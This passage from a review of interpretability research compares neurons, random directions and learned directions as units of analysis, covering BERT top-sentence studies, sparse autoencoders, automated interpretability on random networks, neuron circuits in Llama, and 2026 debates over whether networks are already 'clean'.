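Dey and colleagues also found that 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer, while reaching the same share takes the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance. Principal components were certain to need fewer directions, because no other set of directions at right angles can capture more variance with the same number. A comparison with random directions is more informative, but they did not make one. Reaching 80% would take roughly 3,000 random directions at right angles in this 4,096-dimensional layer, so by this measure the neurons are only slightly better than random.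 But variance is a poor guide to meaning, since a neuron that fires on one rare object adds little variance and may still be easy to name.

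## Tests in language models

Apart from Network Dissection, most of the image studies compared neurons with directions that researchers had fitted to the data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested random directions again in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They repeated the 2013 experiment with sentences instead of images and added a baseline of randomly chosen sets of examples, which the original experiment lacked.

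### Reading BERT's top sentences

BERT, a language model from 2018, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the final-layer numbers for a marker token at the start of each sentence, a common way to get one vector for the whole sentence. They did this for 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

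They call each of the 768 coordinates a neuron. For each neuron or random direction, they took the ten highest-scoring sentences from one source. Two annotators judged whether the ten sentences shared a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew the source but not whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. The last column of the table counts only the sets that had a pattern.

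| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

These results partly answer Shalizi's objection. People do find themes in random sentences, but far too rarely to explain the patterns they find for neurons and random directions. Random directions did as well as neurons, as Szegedy and colleagues had claimed, but with so few sets the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way.

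However, there was little reason to expect BERT's final-layer coordinates to differ from random directions in interpretability. No activation function acts on these coordinates separately, so they resemble the coordinates of word vectors more than the neurons of AlexNet. The result therefore can't show how random directions compare with neurons in a privileged basis.

The patterns also changed with the source. Neuron 221's top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from the Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from the novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Across the four sources, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

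Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this to clustering in activation space. The sources occupy different regions, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region for each source. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten look alike for the same reason as in the invented ten-class layer. In support, they found that top sentences with a pattern tended to be about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours, which was not true of top sentences without a pattern. Unusual sentences made some patterns recur. For example, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the effect persisted when they removed the most unusual 10% of the Quora sentences.

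"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a particular direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own, but it can supply all ten of the sentences that score highest along a given direction.

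To look for directions that correspond to concepts, they split each source's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time. Within a single source, between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs had one, but only 1.9% had one in all four sources. That is still more than the roughly 0.5% expected if trends in different sources were unrelated, so BERT seems to have some global concepts. They tested only neurons, so the result doesn't show whether global concepts align with neurons more than with other directions.

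The BERT study supports the 2013 comparison but weakens the conclusion Szegedy and colleagues drew from it, because a direction is unlikely to represent a theme that changes with the dataset.

### Learned directions and their baselines

Other researchers were finding that neurons in language models could be hard to interpret even on a single dataset. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) includes a neuron that activates on six unrelated phrases. If superposition causes such mixtures, the remedy is to look for the directions of the features themselves, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. It converts an activation vector x into a longer list f:

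f = ReLU(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

It then reconstructs x as a sum of learned directions, weighted by the entries of f. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and encourages most entries of f to be zero, so that only a few directions describe each input.

A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of directions, so researchers automated how top examples are read. A language model reads texts that activate a direction and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict activations on other texts, and the direction's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

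An early comparison of this kind, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, tested directions learned by sparse coding against neurons, random directions and principal components. About the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but the rest were not noticeably better than neurons. The learned directions may have had an unfair advantage, because each came with a bias, usually negative, that suppressed its weak activations. But even without the bias, they seemed significantly more interpretable than neurons or random directions. These results do not establish whether neurons are more interpretable than random directions.

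### Readable features in untrained models

A good score might also depend little on what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and did the same for versions with random weights. One version used the weights from before training, and others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

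They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the model could not recognise words. For each autoencoder, a language model explained 100 directions and then read passages with some tokens marked. It had to judge from the explanation whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the direction.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores for trained and random weights differed more in the smallest models, where random weights gave lower scores.

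A likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which word it received. A direction that activates on one word is easy to explain, and the explanation predicts its activations well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, directions tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and the spread did not grow in later layers.

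Readable top-activating examples, and even explanations that predict activations, are weak evidence that a network has learned a concept, whether they are for a neuron, a random direction or a learned direction. Heap and colleagues randomised the network's weights rather than the directions, so their experiment doesn't compare neurons with random directions. But it shows that such a comparison should rest on more than readability, for example on how each direction affects the model's output.

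### Small circuits of neurons

Several studies in 2026 made the case for neurons partly by measuring such effects. They looked at MLP blocks, which are small networks inside each layer of a transformer. The hidden units of these blocks are a closer counterpart to AlexNet's neurons than BERT's final-layer coordinates are. In many current models, a hidden unit's activation is

h = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two weighted sums of the block's inputs, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Because the model computes this separately for each unit, the neuron axes form a privileged basis.

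Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units it takes to reproduce one behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model continues a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" or "has". They measured the model's preference for the correct verb, m, after fixing every unit outside a chosen circuit C at its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

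(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the full preference. They also checked that fixing the circuit itself removed the preference.

They chose the units by estimating each one's effect from its activation and how sensitive the output was to it. With their best estimation method, about 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough for perfect results on both checks, which made the neuron circuits about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder directions. With the same standard estimation method for both, circuits built from the coordinates of the blocks' outputs had to be about 100 times larger than those built from MLP neurons. Smaller experiments on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

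Arora and colleagues suggested that the privileged basis explains the difference, because the MLP blocks' outputs have no activation function on each coordinate. This comparison is the closest they came to testing neurons against arbitrary axes, but the outputs also have fewer coordinates than the neurons and contain different information. A direct test would rotate the MLP activations at random and build circuits from the new axes. These circuits would probably be much larger, because a rotation spreads each important neuron's effect over thousands of axes.

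A small circuit could still consist of neurons that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues addressed this with questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. Picking the neurons by hand limits how far the results generalise to other neurons, but the changes in output are evidence that these neurons affect the model's answers, which readable top examples alone can't show.

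### One main job per neuron

In current models h can be positive or negative, so a neuron has two poles, one for each sign. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates came from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. By contrast, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

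Cammarata also disputes the classic evidence for superposition, including some from Cammarata's own work. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found that a car detector in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) appeared to feed into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of those neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron reads the combination, so the network was not storing anything there.

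Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than mixing unrelated ones. These results are a serious problem for the view that InceptionV1 mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, but they do not rule out superposition in other networks.

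The 90% estimate is harder to interpret. Cammarata notes that it depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as a single thing. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a neuron's strongest activations came almost entirely from its main feature even when the neuron also represented others. Finding one main feature among a neuron's strong activations is therefore compatible with superposition. The estimate also covers only neurons. Random directions in BERT often seemed to have a single theme too, so the estimate would be evidence against the 2013 claim only if random directions scored lower in the same audit.

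Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

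Random axes would probably do much worse. After a random rotation, the coordinates of any vector with many entries roughly follow a normal distribution, so the largest 7.8% in absolute value account for only about 38% of its squared length. Discarding the other 62% would probably damage the model's predictions far more. This kind of sparsity is therefore probably specific to the neuron axes, although a rarely active neuron may still be hard to name.

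Tigges and colleagues also tested descriptions of neurons written by AI agents. A model that read the descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, it only had to distinguish those passages from random text, which is easier than telling apart passages on similar topics. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage to the network's predictions. The test avoids the problem that Heap and colleagues raised, because a description can't restore the predictions of a network that has learned nothing. Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with a set of random directions.

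### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, in research for Anthropic's Fellows Program, judged neurons by their effects as well as by what activates them. As they explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated inputs but always push the output towards the same word. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the output towards "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

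Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This does not contradict earlier reports of polysemantic neurons, which were mostly about neurons' inputs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and that a unit can meet one and fail another. Someone reading the top examples of the "John" neuron, for instance, might well call it polysemantic.

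The 1% figure also covers only neurons, so it doesn't show how they compare with random directions. A random vector might rarely add two unrelated concepts too, because it adds no recognisable concept. It would be more informative to compare how often neurons and random vectors each add exactly one concept.

### Larger models and narrower samples

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The post fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the share of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model needed per token.

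In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell, so the number needed rose.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
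| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers cast doubt on the idea that a person could read a large model neuron by neuron. They do not show that individual neurons are hard to interpret, since a larger model may represent more things at once. They also are not direct evidence about the 2013 claim, because the post compares models with one another, not neurons with random directions.

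The 7.8% figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the Goodfire procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the required share to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, an expert neuron's strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the model had sent to that neuron's expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with K-means instead of by expert, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the inputs. At the time of the post, inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

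In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results rest on and proposed tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The BERT study gives a good reason to run these tests, since anyone who looked only at questions from Quora would have thought neuron 221 had one clear meaning.
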